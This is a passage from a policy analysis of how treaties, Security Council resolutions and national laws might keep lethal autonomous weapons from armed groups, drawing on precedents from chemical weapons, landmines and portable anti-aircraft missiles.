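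States that want rules sooner could negotiate elsewhere, and Løvold thinks they now must. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, after the convention had only restricted the mines. Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive. A treaty made without the main producers could be stricter but would bind fewer of the states whose weapons might reach armed groups.

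### Non-state actors in the draft text

The text that the experts adopted in September does not deal with how armed groups acquire autonomous weapons. One of the guiding principles that members affirmed in 2019 comes closer. Under it, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups", along with physical security and protection against hacking. *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons policy, objected that the same words could apply to any weapon. It also opposed the word "terrorist", because every side in a war can commit crimes of terror.

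The December 2025 draft came closer to a rule. It would have required states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law (GGE on LAWS). This would have left a large gap, because a drone that attacks only tanks can be lawful, and the rule would have let a state give one to any militia. Another paragraph would have required states to prevent and suppress violations of international law by people under their jurisdiction. That might cover a person who misuses a weapon, but it does not mention someone who only obtains one.

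On 3 September 2026 the chair deleted the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted that the revised text did not address transfer and diversion. The paragraph does not seem to have been restored. The following week, the chair's summary of the adopted report covered human control, risk reduction and accountability but not transfers.

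The gap is easy to fill, because the convention's own protocols already restrict transfers of other weapons. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids members to transfer them to "any State or non-State entity". The 1996 rules on mines let members transfer them only to states or authorised state agencies, and in a civil war on a member's territory the rules bind the rebels as well as the government. Russia and the United States have accepted both protocols. The chair said the deleted subject could return in future negotiations, so the drafters could copy either clause in 2027.

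### How a treaty might slow the spread

O'Neill and colleagues expected finished military weapons to reach armed groups mainly from states. A treaty that kept such weapons out of arsenals would leave fewer for a sponsor to give away or for rebels to loot. Most of the proposals in Geneva would restrict autonomous weapons rather than abolish them, so the effect depends on which types are banned. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That limit would exclude targets such as a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians by the afternoon. The ban on targeting people matters most for diffusion, because someone planning to attack a crowd would want weapons that do this. However, new software could turn a tank-hunting drone into one that targets people.

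A duty to prevent transfers would cover sponsors more directly, because it would make delivering a weapon to a friendly militia unlawful whatever the militia did with it. But the drones that may have attacked on their own in Libya arrived in a country already under a United Nations arms embargo, which binds every state. The embargo gave investigators a reason to report the delivery but did not stop it.

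Such treaties usually require members to make the forbidden conduct a crime at home, so that police can act before an attack. They can also influence states that never join. The United States has not joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, but it stopped exporting them in 1992 and kept to that until 2024, when it agreed to send some to Ukraine.

A good argument against a treaty is that rules for states and manufacturers would not affect the weapons most likely to spread, because someone can put downloaded software on a shop-bought drone without an arms factory or an export licence.

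Important producers may also refuse to join a treaty. Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, accepted the experts' report only on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations. Its delegate said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, according to another United Nations transcript. Turkey also insisted that the report not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Without access to either, inspectors would struggle to show that a drone cannot choose its own targets.

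A legal threshold for autonomy may not match how these weapons develop. GCSP's *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2018), a Swiss policy paper on keeping these weapons from non-state actors, describes their spread as a gradual increase in autonomy, with no single moment of arrival. Under such a threshold, a drone with terminal guidance would probably stay legal to sell, and its buyer could make it autonomous later.

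Rules on autonomous weapons would also put the states that obey them at a disadvantage. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland began leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. A government that faces heavy jamming would have a similar reason to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons. The argument is weaker for a clause that only forbids arming non-state actors, since it would limit a state's own defence very little.

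### Chemical weapons

In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent it had made, in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Two years later the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. It bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and international inspectors check members' stocks and chemical plants. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

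Armed groups used chemical weapons more often after the treaty banning them than before it. IHS Conflict Monitor, a commercial tracking service, counted at least 52 chemical attacks by Islamic State in Iraq and Syria up to November 2016. The group made its own mustard agent and also used chlorine, which governments can't take off the market because water companies need it.

The weapons were crude, though, and killed few people compared with the group's ordinary bombs. The treaty helped keep better ones out of reach. In 2016, while Islamic State held the Libyan city of Sirte, a Danish-led operation shipped about 500 tonnes of chemicals out of the country for destruction. The treaty did much more to limit the weapons that armed groups could steal than the ones they could make.

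### Anti-personnel mines

The Mine Ban Treaty, in force since 1999, bans all anti-personnel mines. More than 50 countries once made them. Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaigners, now lists about a dozen producers, and the legal trade has almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, then rose again with the wars in Afghanistan, Syria and Yemen.

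Much of the rise came from mines that armed groups made themselves. Landmine Monitor 2024 reported that such groups were laying mines in at least five countries or territories, including Colombia and Myanmar. A ban on factory-made weapons didn't remove the demand for them, and the groups could build a substitute.

Since 2000, more than 50 armed groups have signed a pledge against anti-personnel mines through Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that negotiates with them, and several have destroyed their stocks. Groups that want international recognition are probably the most willing to sign, so the pledges are weak evidence of how other groups would behave. But they show that a norm can influence an insurgency that governs territory. Cartels and lone attackers have no comparable reason to care about such norms.

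### Portable anti-aircraft missiles

No treaty has ever dealt specifically with portable anti-aircraft missiles, which one or two people can carry and fire. In 2003 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to export them only to governments or to agents that a government has specifically authorised. The United States has since paid to destroy tens of thousands of surplus missiles in other countries.

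Attacks on civilian aircraft became rarer after the 1990s. The controls probably helped, but wars in Angola and Sudan, where rebels had often fired such missiles, also ended in those years.

The failures mostly came from state stocks. Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya had acquired about 20,000 of the missiles, and many disappeared after it fell in 2011. United Nations investigators later traced some to Mali. In January 2014, militants in Egypt's Sinai used one to shoot down a military helicopter. But hardly any group has managed to build its own, so groups usually can't get the missiles without a sponsor or a looted depot.

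Homemade autonomous weapons are like improvised mines, but finished military systems are more like portable missiles, since few groups could manufacture them and rules for suppliers could keep them scarce. Missiles also wear out in storage, and their batteries are especially hard to replace. Software doesn't wear out this way, so rules for suppliers would do less to limit its spread once it had leaked.

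### Duties that already bind armed groups and their suppliers

Humanitarian law applies to armed groups whether or not they have signed a treaty. An article in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 sets minimum rules for every party to a civil war, and customary law adds a ban on attacking civilians. Commanders are personally liable, and the International Criminal Court has convicted members of armed groups from Congo, Mali and Uganda.

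These rules govern how a group fights, so they don't forbid it to own an autonomous weapon. They apply only when the fighting is intense enough to count as an armed conflict and the group is organised enough to count as a party to it. Police and ordinary courts have to deal with everyone else.

Arming rebels in another country is usually already illegal. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated international law by arming and training the Contras in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment, and no later court has found an easy way to make a powerful sponsor comply.

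The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 24 December 2014, requires members to refuse exports that they know will be used in war crimes, to assess the risks of other exports, and to act against diversion. Its coverage fits this problem badly:

- It lists conventional arms such as combat aircraft and missiles, which can include large armed drones but not a camera drone from a shop.
- It covers some parts and components but not software, so a state could send a militia the files for a targeting system without breaking it.
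- It contains no express ban on arming non-state actors, partly because the United States opposed one.

Russia and Iran never signed. The United States signed but did not ratify.

The United Nations Security Council can bind every state without requiring them to sign a treaty. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered all states to stop the supply of weapons to terrorists. Its resolution 2370, adopted in 2017, condemned the flow of weapons, including drones and their components, to Islamic State, al-Qaeda and their affiliates. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, published guidelines for carrying out that resolution. For homemade bombs, the guidelines include early measures such as national policy and legislation. The Council's counter-terrorism committee added non-binding guiding principles on drones in December 2023.

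The Council's measures also depend on which groups it treats as terrorists. They cover al-Qaeda affiliates such as JNIM, but the Council's counter-terrorism lists do not include Hezbollah or Mexican cartels. Suppliers may ignore the Council even when it has named a group. It has forbidden arms deliveries to the Houthis since 2015, but Iranian weapons have kept arriving.

UN Security Council resolution 1540 could serve as a model for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The 2004 resolution, which passed unanimously, requires every state to make it a crime for non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to guard related materials. A similar resolution could take effect within months. Russia and the United States might accept it more readily than a treaty, because it would not restrict their own arsenals. Many governments disliked having the Council's fifteen members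 legislate for everyone in 2004 and would probably object again. Autonomous weapons are also much harder to define than nerve agents, and permanent members could insist on wording that exempted the groups they support.

In countries at peace, national criminal law is the main legal control on these weapons. The British student who 3D-printed an attack drone for Islamic State received a life sentence in December 2023 under ordinary terrorism law, and prosecutors did not have to prove anything about autonomy. American law goes further for portable anti-aircraft missiles, with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison for unlawful possession since 2004.

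The main gap concerns freelance developers, because in most countries writing or publishing targeting software is a crime only if prosecutors can show that the developer meant to help an attack. A treaty could require members to create a specific offence, but a broad one would threaten researchers and companies whose software recognises vehicles for ordinary reasons. A narrow one that required proof of intent would add little to existing laws against assisting terrorism. Neither offence would help where the developer's own government wants the software, as Russia's may have wanted the freelancers' drone swarm.
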